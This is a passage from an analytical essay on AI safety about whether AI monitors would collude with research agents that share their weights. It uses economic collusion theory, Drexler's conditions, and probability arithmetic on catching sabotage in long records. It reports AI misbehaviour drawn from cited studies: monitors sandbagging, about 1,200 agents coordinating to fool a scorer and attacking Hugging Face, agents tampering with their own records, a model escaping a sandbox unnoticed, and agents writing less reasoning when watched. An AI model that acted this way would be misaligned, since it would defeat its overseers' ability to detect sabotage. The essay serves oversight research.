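These solutions need a result that the principal can observe. A developer that wants faster code has one, because it can run the code and time it. In alignment research, the developer may have only proxies whose meaning is disputed. Without a clear result, errors are harder to find, as Bowkis and colleagues argue, and the principal loses one of its best ways to keep a supervisor honest.

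A supervisor can also help an agent by not looking. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add this possibility to Tirole's model by letting the agent pay the supervisor to stop monitoring, so there is never any evidence to hide. The equivalent in AI research would be a monitor that deliberately reads a trajectory carelessly, which is a form of sandbagging. In their model, the principal can ignore this kind of collusion if supervision is likely to produce information with little effort. That may be the case when the monitor reviews a short program, but it is less obviously so when it reviews several days of research.

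### Models are not paid

The analogy fails at an important point, because coalitions in Tirole's theory form when the agent can secretly give the supervisor something. AI models don't earn wages, and a research agent has no money to offer its monitor. A monitor with no stake in the result is like the engineer on a fixed wage, who told the truth when no one could pay a bribe. So the theory alone gives no reason to expect two instances of a model to collude.

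Colluders can secretly compensate each other without money, and Tirole expected that they usually would. He cited the sociologist Michel Crozier's studies of a Paris accounting office and the French state tobacco monopoly, which found that foremen usually sided with their workers and that managers had trouble getting information from them. But foremen work with the same people for years, and Tirole argues that long relationships help coalitions last. An instance that reads one trajectory and then stops has no such relationship with the agent, unless the developer gives it a memory of earlier cases.

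Unlike a foreman and a worker, two instances of one model share the same weights. If the agent has a reason to sabotage the work, the monitor may want the same outcome, and the agent would not need to bribe it. In the calculation above, b would be the value that the monitor places on the sabotage succeeding. The developer might have no reward to offer that the monitor valued more.

The closest thing to paying a monitor is training it. A developer can plant flaws in research and reward the monitor for finding them, which makes it more likely to report flaws in future. But this changes the model's tendencies, whereas a wage gives someone a reason to act against their own wishes. The developer can also reward the monitor only for finding flaws the developer already knows about, and the training may not carry over to other flaws. Punishing a model is also unlike punishing a person. A developer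 can retrain or retire a model, but the instance that kept quiet has usually finished its work by then, and whether a model would care what happens to later instances is an empirical question.

A supervisor's silence is just as hard to interpret when nobody is paid. But economics can't settle whether a monitor would have a reason to keep quiet, because that depends on what models are like.

### What the interviewed experts expected

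The AI Security Institute has also asked experts how well oversight will hold up. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on interviews with 25 people from leading AI developers, government, nonprofits and universities, along with earlier research and the team's own analysis. The report lists most of the experts by name, but some preferred to stay anonymous. A group of this size can show what well-informed people worry about, but not how common those worries are in the field.

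Taylor and colleagues concluded from both the experts and the literature that current oversight depends on features of AI models that are likely to disappear unless developers act to preserve them. For example, models still do much of their reasoning in text that people can read, and they have only a limited ability to behave differently when someone is testing them. The team identified more than twenty ways oversight could get worse. It called a problem "likely" if it saw a 55 to 75 percent chance that the problem would reach a given severity before AI research was fully automated. These ratings were the team's own, and the experts didn't necessarily endorse all of its recommendations.

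The interviews covered oversight in general, so they are only indirect evidence about research or collusion. They bear most directly on the added step from honest to deliberate errors. At present, a saboteur's chain of thought may reveal the sabotage. If models did most of their reasoning in a form that people can't read, monitors would have to rely on the agent's actions, and a deliberate error could look exactly like an honest one. Taylor's summary describes monitoring actions alone as a baseline for tasks where harmful actions are obviously incriminating, but many choices in a research project are not obviously incriminating.

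The experts disagreed about whether this will happen, and the AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists four of their disputes. They disagreed about whether models that reason internally will replace those that reason in text, and whether developers could prevent harm by watching what agents do and blocking or undoing anything suspicious. They also disagreed about how much researchers can learn from staged situations that tempt a model to misbehave, and whether a model trained to be honest will stay honest in real use. Many of the experts thought that honesty training and similar methods could become a central part of oversight with enough effort. The institute itself thought that existing methods largely work well for today's systems.

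The institute tracked these features for several months in pre-release tests of new models, then published a follow-up on December 2. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the features were weakening, some faster than the team had expected in May.

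## The case that research can be checked and collusion prevented

If a developer can check a piece of research without relying on the agent that did it or the monitor that read it, it doesn't matter much whether the two would collude. Developers can already check some research this way. For the rest, they may be able to arrange the work so that collusion is unlikely to succeed. Either of these arguments could hold if the other failed.

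### Research that experiments can judge

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks what it would take for AIs to do alignment research safely and at least as well as the best human experts. He points out that people can evaluate either a piece of work or the process that produced it. To judge whether a physics textbook is accurate, you can check the equations or ask who wrote it, and most people do some of each. Researchers usually have good reason to think that a human colleague is trying to do good work, but they have less reason to think so of an AI agent, so they have to check the work itself more carefully.

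Some kinds of research are easier to check than others. The easiest kind aims to improve a number, such as how accurately a model predicts text. In ordinary science, researchers also have to decide whether an experiment was well designed and what its result means. Physicists and biologists still tend to reach agreement, and Carlsmith attributes much of this to experiments and to formal methods such as mathematical proof. Fields with less of either progress more slowly. Economists, for example, often can't run controlled experiments. In what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, which includes philosophy and forecasting the distant future, people can do little except think and argue, and many disagreements never end.

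Some alignment research is mostly empirical, such as studying whether a change to training makes a model more honest, and some is mostly conceptual, such as deciding which dangers to plan for. Carlsmith would automate the empirical part first and use it to make the rest safer. With huge amounts of expert-level experimental work, a developer could test methods of oversight on a scale that people can't manage. It could study whether breaking a hard evaluation into small pieces helps, how much researchers can learn from a model's internal workings, and whether good behavior on work that people can check predicts good behavior on work that they can't. The developer would then use the methods that held up to judge the conceptual research.

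Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that the first stage doesn't need major conceptual advances that no experiment could test. He also expects commercial pressure to help, because a company that wants to sell AI for biology or business strategy has to learn how to evaluate that work. But he warns that the solutions might come too late for alignment if AI research speeds up well before the other sciences do.

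So far the argument assumes that the agents aren't scheming. If they might be, Carlsmith sees several options. A developer could use models that have no long-term goals to scheme for, perhaps because they do only short, limited tasks. It could try to detect and prevent scheming. As a temporary measure, it could even get research from scheming models, if it could check the work thoroughly, stop the models from holding back, and keep them from doing catastrophic harm. Carlsmith writes that this last idea "should scare us." He thinks it has a better chance with empirical work than with conceptual work, because the developer couldn't rely on the models' good intentions when judging the results.

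### A proof of 17 million lines

Mathematics has the clearest example of checking a result without having to trust whoever produced it. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is closely connected to how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A person reading one line per second without sleep would need more than six months to finish it. Lean's community certified the proof as correct on November 21, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

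Lean accepts a step only if it follows, by fixed rules, from axioms, definitions and steps already accepted. A mathematician checking the proof can therefore leave almost all of it unread. They still need to confirm that the final statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the proof doesn't assume anything unusual, and that the checking program works. The statement is only a few lines long, and anyone who distrusts one checking program can run another.

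If Claude had wanted to pass off a false proof, putting the bad step on line nine million would not have helped, because Lean checks every line the same way. Claude also had no monitor to collude with, since Lean has no aims and can't choose to let an error through.

On November 25 a version of 76,000 lines appeared, less than half a percent of the original length. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both versions with computer checks, which he reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Since both passed, the long version is as certain as the short one, though a person who wants to understand why the hypothesis is true would much prefer the short one. In Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), the researcher Thang Luong expects mathematicians to suffer "proof indigestion" as AI produces results faster than people can review them. That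 would limit how well people understand the results, but a sound checker that reads every line would still catch a false step, however long the record.

### What a checker leaves open

Most research doesn't end in a proof. Google DeepMind contrasts mathematics with sciences in which testing an idea is still slow and expensive, and reports that in most fields the gap between proposing ideas and validating them is widening. In one encouraging case, Gary Peltz of Stanford University picked two existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring, and DeepMind's Co-Scientist agent picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, but two of the agent's blocked the fibrosis.

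Peltz didn't need to trust the agent or follow its reasoning to learn this. If the agent had secretly picked useless drugs, they would have failed the same test. But the test required laboratory work, and someone had to judge whether cells in a dish were a good enough stand-in for a patient's liver, which the experiment alone couldn't show.

The honesty study has the same limits. Software can confirm that the agent used the settings it reported, that it scored both models with the same script, and that the four-point improvement follows from the scores. If the developer suspects the agent trained one of the models carelessly, the developer can retrain both. But no program can certify that the 200 questions measure honesty, or that a model that is honest on a test will also be honest when it could gain something by lying. If the questions don't measure honesty, a second team that used them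 would get the same misleading result.

Mathematicians have agreed for more than 160 years on what a proof of the Riemann hypothesis must show. Nobody has an equally precise and accepted statement of "this model is safe" to give to a checker. If an agent writes the statement, its proof could be flawless and still prove the wrong thing. Carlsmith accepts that a safety case is partly a conceptual project, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. His plan therefore reduces how much judgment a developer has to take on trust but doesn't eliminate it, and Bowkis and colleagues worry most about errors in that kind of judgment.

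The reduction could still be large. A developer doesn't have to repeat every study, because an agent that can't predict which ones the developer will repeat takes a risk with each one it sabotages. If the developer repeats a random fraction f of all studies, and the sabotage involves k of them, the chance of repeating at least one sabotaged study is

1 − (1 − f)^k.

If the developer repeats one study in ten and the agent has sabotaged ten, the chance of repeating at least one sabotaged study is about 65 percent. If the agent has sabotaged only one, the chance is 10 percent, so the developer should also repeat any study on which a decision depends. These figures overstate the protection, though, because repeating a study exposes false results and careless training much better than it exposes a badly chosen question. Repeating open-ended work is also slow and expensive when doing it once takes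 days and costs thousands of dollars.

### Conditions that colluders need

When the developer does need an AI's judgment, it can try to make that judgment independent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, challenged the belief that highly capable AI systems would inevitably collude and so could not usefully check one another. He argued that collusion among AI systems, as among people, depends on circumstances, and that whoever builds the systems controls most of those circumstances. He restated the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025).

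Drexler lists six conditions that make collusion easier and six opposite conditions that make it harder. The last column of the table applies them to a research agent and a single monitor that share the same weights.

| Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder | An agent and one monitor with the same weights |
|---|---|---|
| Few participants | Many participants | Only two |
| The plan can survive a defector | One defector ruins the plan | One report could ruin it, if the developer acts on the report |
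| Similar histories and aims | Different histories and opposed aims | The same training, and possibly the same aims |
| Free communication | A few narrow channels | The monitor has to read what the agent wrote, but the agent needn't see a reply |
| Repeated dealings, with each side able to see what the other did | One-time decisions that others can't easily observe | Usually one-time, unless the developer gives the monitor a memory |
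| Everyone knows that these conditions hold | Participants don't know the circumstances that matter | Depends on what the developer tells them and what they can infer |

An agent and a copy reviewing its work can collude more easily because they are similar and few in number, but a one-time review gives them little chance to build trust. A developer could make collusion harder by adding monitors from other model families, giving each a separate task, and starting each review without any record of earlier ones. It could also reward monitors for exposing faults, so that their aims conflict with those of an agent trying to hide its faults.

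Drexler argues that developers would want much of this anyway, because competing systems tend to produce better answers and a varied group of critics catches more mistakes. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* extends the idea to large projects by dividing the work so that no single system controls all of it. Some models compete to propose plans, others compete to find problems in them, and people use that advice to choose a plan. Specialized agents then carry out the steps, while separate systems watch the budget, progress and compliance with rules, and report to people.

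Using different monitors can make sabotage more likely to be reported. If each monitor has a 30 percent chance of reporting a certain act of sabotage, five that decide independently have an 83 percent chance of producing at least one report (1 − 0.7⁵), while five copies that always decide alike have the same 30 percent chance as one. Variety can also increase false alarms. If each independent monitor raises a false alarm on 5 percent of honest studies, at least one of the five will do so on about 23 percent, and someone has to investigate those studies.

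More monitors also make silence a worse bet for each one. As in the calculation about Tirole's supervisor, let b be the value that a monitor places on the sabotage succeeding and R the reward for reporting it. Assume there is no penalty for silence and that a single report is enough to stop the sabotage. If the monitor thinks that each of n other monitors will keep quiet with probability p, independently of the rest, it does better to keep quiet only if

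pⁿb > R.

Suppose b is 10 and R is 2. With one other monitor, staying silent is the better choice if p is above 20 percent. With five others, p has to be above about 72 percent. So a modest reward might break up a large group whose members can't rely on one another, even if they all want the sabotage to succeed.

### Coordination without contact

The best-known reply to Drexler is that systems much more intelligent than people could rely on one another without communicating. Each could work out how the others were likely to reason, see that they would all do better by keeping quiet, and keep quiet as long as it expected the others to do the same. In the calculation above, p would be close to 1, and adding monitors would hardly matter. If p were 99 percent, five others would all keep quiet 95 percent of the time. The systems would also understand that the developer had designed the rewards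 to divide them.

AI systems wouldn't need the same goals to collude. Two systems with very different goals might both rather gamble on which of them gets its way than have people switch them both off. Some of Drexler's defenders answer that systems with different goals are rivals, and have no more reason to trust each other than to side with people. A system that was even partly on the side of people might also prefer to expose the others. The argument that systems with different goals could collude is therefore strongest when every system would rather see people lose control than see its rivals fail, and there is no obvious reason to expect that of a varied group.

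Drexler answers that a system capable of such reasoning would also realize that some of the others were unlike it. They might have different knowledge, a narrower job or a reward for finding deception, which would make collusion look risky. The disagreement is largely about how well such systems could predict one another, and no one can yet test this on the kind of systems the critics have in mind. Drexler also claims only that some arrangements would prevent collusion, so an example of one that fails doesn't refute the claim. But a developer needs to know that its own arrangement would prevent collusion.

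Copies are a more immediate difficulty. A monitor that recognizes the agent's work as a copy's doesn't need superhuman intelligence to guess how the agent thinks, because it can infer this from what it would have done itself. If it also treats its own choice as a sign of what its copies will choose, p is no longer an independent guess about strangers. Drexler accepts that developers should sometimes treat several copies as a single source of information, and notes that many jobs, such as designing and testing, need systems that aren't copies. Someone could accept the argument for a large, varied group and still doubt it for a pair of copies. Experiments on whether models cooperate with or report one another can show whether today's copies behave this way.

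Variety may also be harder to get than it seemed in 2019. The report came out a month before OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early language model. Since then, the leading developers have built general models that learn from much of the same text. Drexler has argued that these models can easily play different roles in a larger system. But if a developer tells one instance of a model to do research and another to criticize it, both instances still have the same weights. A monitor from another company would be more independent, but it might be less capable, and the developer might not want to show its unpublished research to a competitor's model. Communication is also hard to restrict, because research agents often need shared files and internet access.

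None of this defeats the argument that developers can make collusion harder. Even imperfect separation would remove some opportunities to collude, and using a second model family is much easier than solving alignment. But the argument is weakest for the cheapest arrangement, in which one copy of a model checks another.

### Why low risk today may not last

In August 2026, Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the misalignment of its models was low as of July 15. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of this argument in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the limits of what the models could do, and much less to safeguards or alignment training. They considered the company's case "far from adequate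 for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, and the company could veto or redact what they wrote, though it made no redactions. Examples in the internal version that were missing from the public one led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

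Anthropic's claims are weakest for the kind of misalignment that would make collusion most likely. Anthropic considers it "likely" that it would prevent catastrophic harm from sandbagging spread across a lot of work if the cause were a fault it already knew about or one that appeared only in certain contexts. For a hidden fault that affected a model's behavior everywhere, it considers prevention only "somewhat likely" and relies more on the claim that such a fault is very unlikely to exist. An agent and a monitor with the same weights would presumably both have the fault. Anthropic also included Claude's review of the risk assessment, which can help find mistakes but provides little independent evidence about Claude.

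Suppose we estimate the risk of a catastrophe by multiplying the probabilities that a model is badly misaligned, that the safeguards fail, and that the model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe if they do. If these are 20, 50 and 1 percent, to use invented numbers, the risk is 0.1 percent. If a later model raises only the third probability, to 50 percent, the risk is 5 percent, fifty times higher, although the developer has become no worse at alignment or oversight. So if a finding rests on the third probability being low, it applies to the models that METR considered, but we can infer little from it about their successors. A more capable model might also be better at getting past the safeguards, which would raise the second probability.

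The estimate of m may not improve on its own either. In March, METR (2026) warned in its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 that alignment tests may mean less if models notice they are being tested. Anthropic acknowledges this too, and lists as a limitation of its case that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as the models get larger.

METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz reports. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

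Carlsmith's plan depends on a period in which AI models are good enough to do valuable safety research but can't yet cause a catastrophe, even if they try. METR's reviews are some evidence that AI developers are in such a period now. The reviews don't show how long it will last, and research that makes models more capable could shorten it.

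## Whether long records help those who hide or those who read

A long trajectory gives a dishonest agent more places to hide something harmful, but also gives an honest monitor more evidence to read. Which effect is larger depends mostly on how many steps the sabotage takes and how often the monitor mistakes honest steps for sabotage.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a monitor judges each step of a run separately, where a step is one command or one edit, together with the reasoning behind it. If the monitor wrongly flags a fraction a of honest steps, and its mistakes are independent of one another, an honest run of n steps raises at least one false alarm with probability

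1 − (1 − a)ⁿ.

A monitor that wrongly flags 0.1 percent of honest steps would raise at least one false alarm in about 2 percent of 20-step tasks and about 99 percent of 5,000-step runs. To limit false alarms to 1 percent of the long runs, a developer would need a monitor that wrongly flags about 2 honest steps in a million, a rate 500 times lower.

The same arithmetic can work against a saboteur, as it did for a developer that repeats studies at random. If the monitor notices each of s sabotaged steps with probability d, the chance that it notices at least one is

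1 − (1 − d)ˢ.

If the sabotage takes 50 steps and the monitor notices each one 5 percent of the time, it notices at least one about 92 percent of the time. With five steps of sabotage the chance is 23 percent, and with one step it is 5 percent. These chances don't depend on the length of the whole run, so a longer run helps the monitor only if the agent needs more steps to sabotage it. If one wrong line in a script is enough however long the run is, the extra steps only add false alarms.

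The 92 percent is also less useful than it looks, because honest runs get flags too. In a 5,000-step run with 50 steps of sabotage, the monitor flags an average of 2.5 sabotaged steps and about 5 honest ones. An honest run of the same length also has about 5 flags, so the developer has to tell runs with about 5 flags from runs with 7 or 8. If it investigated only runs with at least 11 flags, it would investigate 1.4 percent of the honest runs and 13 percent of the sabotaged ones.

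Checking each flag would work better. Suppose a second, more careful reader examines every flagged step, confirms half of those that are sabotage and wrongly confirms one false alarm in 500. About 1 percent of honest runs would then end in a confirmed alarm, compared with about 72 percent of sabotaged runs. The second reader would have to examine only five to eight steps per run, so it could be slow and expensive. It could be a person, or an agent that repeats part of the experiment. But it would have to correctly dismiss 499 out of 500 false alarms, which would be hard when the flagged step is a debatable research choice.

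### When the errors are not independent

All these figures are calculated as if the monitor's verdicts on different steps were independent. In practice, false alarms probably cluster. A monitor might flag an agent's unusual way of organizing files hundreds of times in one run and never in the next. The average rate could still be 0.1 percent, but far fewer than 99 percent of long runs would contain a false alarm. Clustered alarms are also quicker to dismiss, because one explanation covers them all.

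Missed sabotage probably clusters too, which is bad for the developer. A monitor that fails to recognize why one step is harmful is unlikely to recognize it the next time. If the 50 steps were five tricks repeated ten times each, and the monitor always gave the same verdict on the same trick, it would have five chances to catch the agent instead of 50. The probability of catching it would fall from 92 percent to 23 percent.

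Collusion is the extreme case. A monitor that has decided to report nothing will stay silent whether the sabotage takes five steps or five thousand. A longer record also doesn't help if the monitor shares the agent's blind spot. So the repeated chances to catch sabotage help the developer only to the extent that the monitor is willing and able to use them.

Relationships between steps can also help the monitor, provided it doesn't judge each step alone. One odd choice may lead it to look harder at the next, and twenty choices that all favor the same result are more suspicious together than separately.

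Repeated chances affect how agents behave as well as how monitors perform. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports results from Gray Swan, an AI security company that measured how often models cheat to pass a check instead of doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 percent across 25 scenarios, while two recent Claude models cheated 4.1 percent of the time. If an agent met a hundred independent opportunities in a long run, it would cheat at least once 55 percent of the time at the lower rate and 98 percent at the higher one. A developer can therefore expect to see some cheating even from a model that usually behaves well. But an agent that deliberately sabotages research doesn't act at random. It might behave perfectly for 4,999 steps and sabotage the next, so a clean record over many runs is weaker evidence against sabotage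 than against a habit of cheating.

### Finding one fact and combining many

To notice a pattern across a whole run, a monitor has to read and remember a lot of text. This text is measured in tokens, which in English are usually a little shorter than a word. In December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test in which agents had to break into a simulated company network. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra lasted 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. The record of such a run is probably much shorter than 73 million tokens, because an agent processes the same text many times as it works, but it could easily still be too long for a monitor to read at once. *SCOUT* (2026) gives a million tokens as the standard limit for leading commercial models.

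Models are very good at finding a single fact within that limit. In the usual test, researchers hide a sentence in a long, irrelevant text and ask the model about it. *SCOUT* calls leading models' scores on this test near-perfect, but warns that the scores give the false impression that long texts are no longer a problem. Models still fail when the answer depends on evidence scattered through the document, or when the text only implies the important information.

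Scores can drop sharply as the text gets longer. *CorpusQA* (2026) tests models on questions that require analyzing a whole collection of documents. With 128,000 tokens of text, GPT-5 scored 82 out of 100 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80. With a million tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 51, and a weaker model, MiniMax-M1-80k, scored 12. These models date from 2025, so the newest models may do considerably better.

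*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (Jain and Velingker, 2026) tested somewhat newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models had to search a list of words for a short sequence that met a rule, such as five words in a row in alphabetical order. The artificial lists had about 128,000 tokens, and lists taken from real documents had up to 365,000. The strongest models did well on several of the simplest versions, but performance fell sharply on harder ones, such as those with eight decoy sequences, each in alphabetical order except for one swapped pair.

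Most models also did worse when they had to find every sequence that met the rule, although each list contained only one. The correct answer was the same as before, but they now had to rule out every other sequence. Claude Opus 4.6, however, did much better on this version.

A monitor faces both kinds of problem. If an agent types a result in by hand, the monitor has to find one line. If an agent tunes one model carefully on the first day and the other carelessly on the third, each step may look fine on its own, so the monitor has to compare them. To clear an honest run, it has to do something like ruling out every other sequence. Unlike the models in these tests, the monitor can't be told exactly what to look for.

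But monitors don't have to read everything in one pass. A short program could find Jain and Velingker's alphabetical sequences almost instantly, and a monitor that can write code could use the same approach to compare every setting in a run. Developers can also divide the reading among agents. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) tested models on questions about many items, such as how many belong to a certain category. Reading in one pass became less effective at about 40,000 tokens. Beyond that length, a fairly small model that split the text among many agents, each limited to 8,000 tokens, matched GPT-5.4.

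Splitting a long record among several agents works well for counting, because each agent can count its own part and pass on the total, but it may work less well for finding sabotage. If one method was tuned carefully and another carelessly, the agent that reads about the careful tuning has no reason to mention it, and the agent that reads about the careless tuning has nothing to compare it with. Someone has to decide in advance what each agent should report, or reread the record when something seems odd.

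Few tests come close to the length of the longest runs. *UNREAL* (2026) goes up to 100 million tokens because existing tests are much shorter, but it uses factual questions about Wikipedia passages. Research records are full of code, failed attempts and references to earlier decisions, which are harder to interpret out of order.

### Reading 1,300 transcripts

The investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best public example of AI models reading a huge body of other models' work. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. Many wanted to fool the automatic scorer because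 their tasks were impossible as instructed. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions. Most were very long, often many millions of tokens. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 150 hours to read a transcript of three million tokens, and nearly a hundred working years to read 1,300 of them.

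The team used about $400,000 in credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript, to have GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. By the third visit, OpenAI was letting the team process 400 million tokens a minute. At that rate, a model could in principle read 1,300 transcripts of three million tokens each in about ten minutes. So with enough money and computing power, AI models can read records that people can't, though the quality of the reading was a bigger problem.

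METR reports that the AI readers wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings. One reader left out a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and the team didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The team tried to check the work by hand, but short extracts made little sense without a lot of context, so it had to rely largely on the AI readers. The team believed a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of their errors.

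One of these errors, especially relevant to collusion, is that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had given a harmful action an inaccurate, innocent-looking description, and the AI reader didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the team asked a second AI reader to review the episode, it replied that the first reader might have overstated the problem, because the other agents had approved the action and the agent might have believed it had the owner's approval too.

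METR had no specific evidence that either reader had deliberately played down the deception. A lenient monitor might have written the same thing, but so might one that had come to accept the agent's account after reading so much of it. If the second explanation is right, long records may make even an honest monitor less critical, because more of what it reads is the agent's explanation. Most of the agents also weren't copies of the reader. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5 percent of them, and nearly all the rest were instances of an internal research model.

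The size of the record also helped the investigators. Because messages connected the agents, the team could often match what one agent wrote with what others read and did. To check how complete its data was, the team randomly sampled 100 messages and looked for the action that had sent each one. It concluded that it had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the main message board. Many agents had also written openly in their reasoning that they wanted to trick the scorer.

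But a long record helps a monitor only if it is accurate, and some of these records were false in places. An automated search found 96 transcripts in which agents had tampered with the record of their own actions. All the cases the team saw were small, obvious tests, but the search had missed several that the team found in other ways.

The agents in this incident were taking cybersecurity tests, not doing research assignments. The investigators knew that something had gone wrong, roughly when, and which company the agents had attacked. A monitor reading an ordinary study wouldn't know whether there was anything to find.

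### Why long reasoning is harder to hide

So far, length has meant the length of the whole record, but the length of the agent's reasoning may matter more. A language model produces each token using a fixed number of layers, which limits how many consecutive steps of reasoning it can do without writing anything down. If a line of thought needs more steps, the model has to write some of it down and read it back. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that the most serious harms would need sophisticated planning, so the plan would probably appear in the model's written reasoning.

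This protection weakens as models learn to do more reasoning without writing it out. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives many of the figures from the December report by Taylor and colleagues at AISI. Without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes at most for earlier models.

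A 40-minute problem is still far shorter than a study that takes several days, and an agent would presumably have to write down most of its reasoning about such a study. But deciding to use the easier test questions may take less than 40 minutes of thought, so the incriminating part of its reasoning could be short even when the research is long.

AISI also tested whether models could leave certain content out of their reasoning when told to. Recent models were better at this than earlier ones, but they still struggled when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. This may be because longer reasoning gives a model more chances to slip. At an invented rate of one slip per 10,000 words on average, a model would get through 1,000 words without a slip about 90 percent of the time, but through 30,000 words only about 5 percent of the time. The models in the test were following explicit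 instructions, and the report has no figures for how often models leave content out in real use.

In a third test, agents tried to escape a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can reach, while monitors could see only their actions. In the weakest simulated sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 percent of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 percent of the runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitors caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. This fits the idea that sabotage with more steps is easier to catch, though complicated actions may also be conspicuous for other reasons.

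These results suggest that an agent's actions are becoming less revealing just as developers may have to rely on them more. 凤凰网 also reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. If agents react this way during research, a run could get longer while its reasoning, the most useful part of the record, gets shorter. OpenAI found a significant decline in how well people and monitors could follow GPT-6 Astra's reasoning. Its agents had also tried to tamper with their own records, but their reasoning remained open in those cases, and METR found no evidence that they had altered that reasoning.

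OpenAI expects the decline to continue, with more intelligent models being harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Its paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two warning signs: how much a model can do without writing its reasoning down, and how well it can control what it writes. Models that predicted text better after their first stage of training could do more unwritten reasoning, as could models with certain design changes. Later training by trial and error, and training on text from other models, could increase a model's control over its written reasoning. OpenAI considers both measures imperfect.

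AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when bad behavior is hard to hide or takes long reasoning. It saw no sign that the decline would reverse on its own.

### How to measure the effect of length

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood. Some methods for studying them already exist. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) proposes measuring monitors' performance to decide how much monitoring an agent needs and to learn what makes agents easier or harder to monitor.

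When AISI studied cheating in its own tests, it revised its monitor several times to reduce false alarms. It then ran the monitor on examples of cheating that people had found by hand, to estimate how much it missed. AISI treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. Cheating that people can find by hand may be the easiest kind for a monitor to find, so the estimate could understate how much the monitor misses.

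Researchers could isolate the effect of length by planting the same sabotage in research runs of 50, 500 and 5,000 steps and adjusting the monitor to raise false alarms on 1 percent of honest runs at each length. Without that adjustment, a monitor could appear to catch more sabotage in long runs just because it flags nearly all of them. If it caught less as the runs got longer, the additional honest work would be hiding the sabotage. They could then keep the length at 5,000 steps and vary the number of sabotaged steps from 1 to 50. If the monitor's verdicts are independent, detection should improve as quickly as the repeated-chance formula predicts. If it improved more slowly, the gap would show how much the monitor's mistakes cluster.

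Each version should include a monitor that reads only actions and one that also reads the agent's reasoning. Researchers could compare a single reader with a team that divides the record. If the team caught planted errors in a single file but missed choices that were suspicious only in combination, the researchers would know that dividing the record had hidden the connection.

The honest runs would account for much of the cost. Even if a monitor raised no false alarms in 300 of them, the researchers could be only about 95 percent confident that its true false-alarm rate was below 1 percent. At $168 each, the median cost in AISI's network test, 300 runs would cost about $50,000. Research runs that cost thousands of dollars each would bring the total to around a million dollars. That is a lot for an academic group, but not for a company that already has a model read nearly all of its agents'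 work.

Outside evaluators could run the experiment on a developer's own systems. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test specific claims, including that the monitors cover all internal use and would detect a rogue agent. These evaluators could also see how long real research runs are, which outsiders mostly have to guess.

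Researchers can't learn from planted sabotage how many steps an agent would choose to use. They would have to assign a team of people or agents to change the conclusions of short and long studies, and count the steps each change took. If the number grew in proportion to the length of the study, a monitor would get more chances to notice sabotage in longer studies. But longer records would mostly favor the saboteur if a few steps were enough to change the result of a week's work.

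## How much freedom research choices allow

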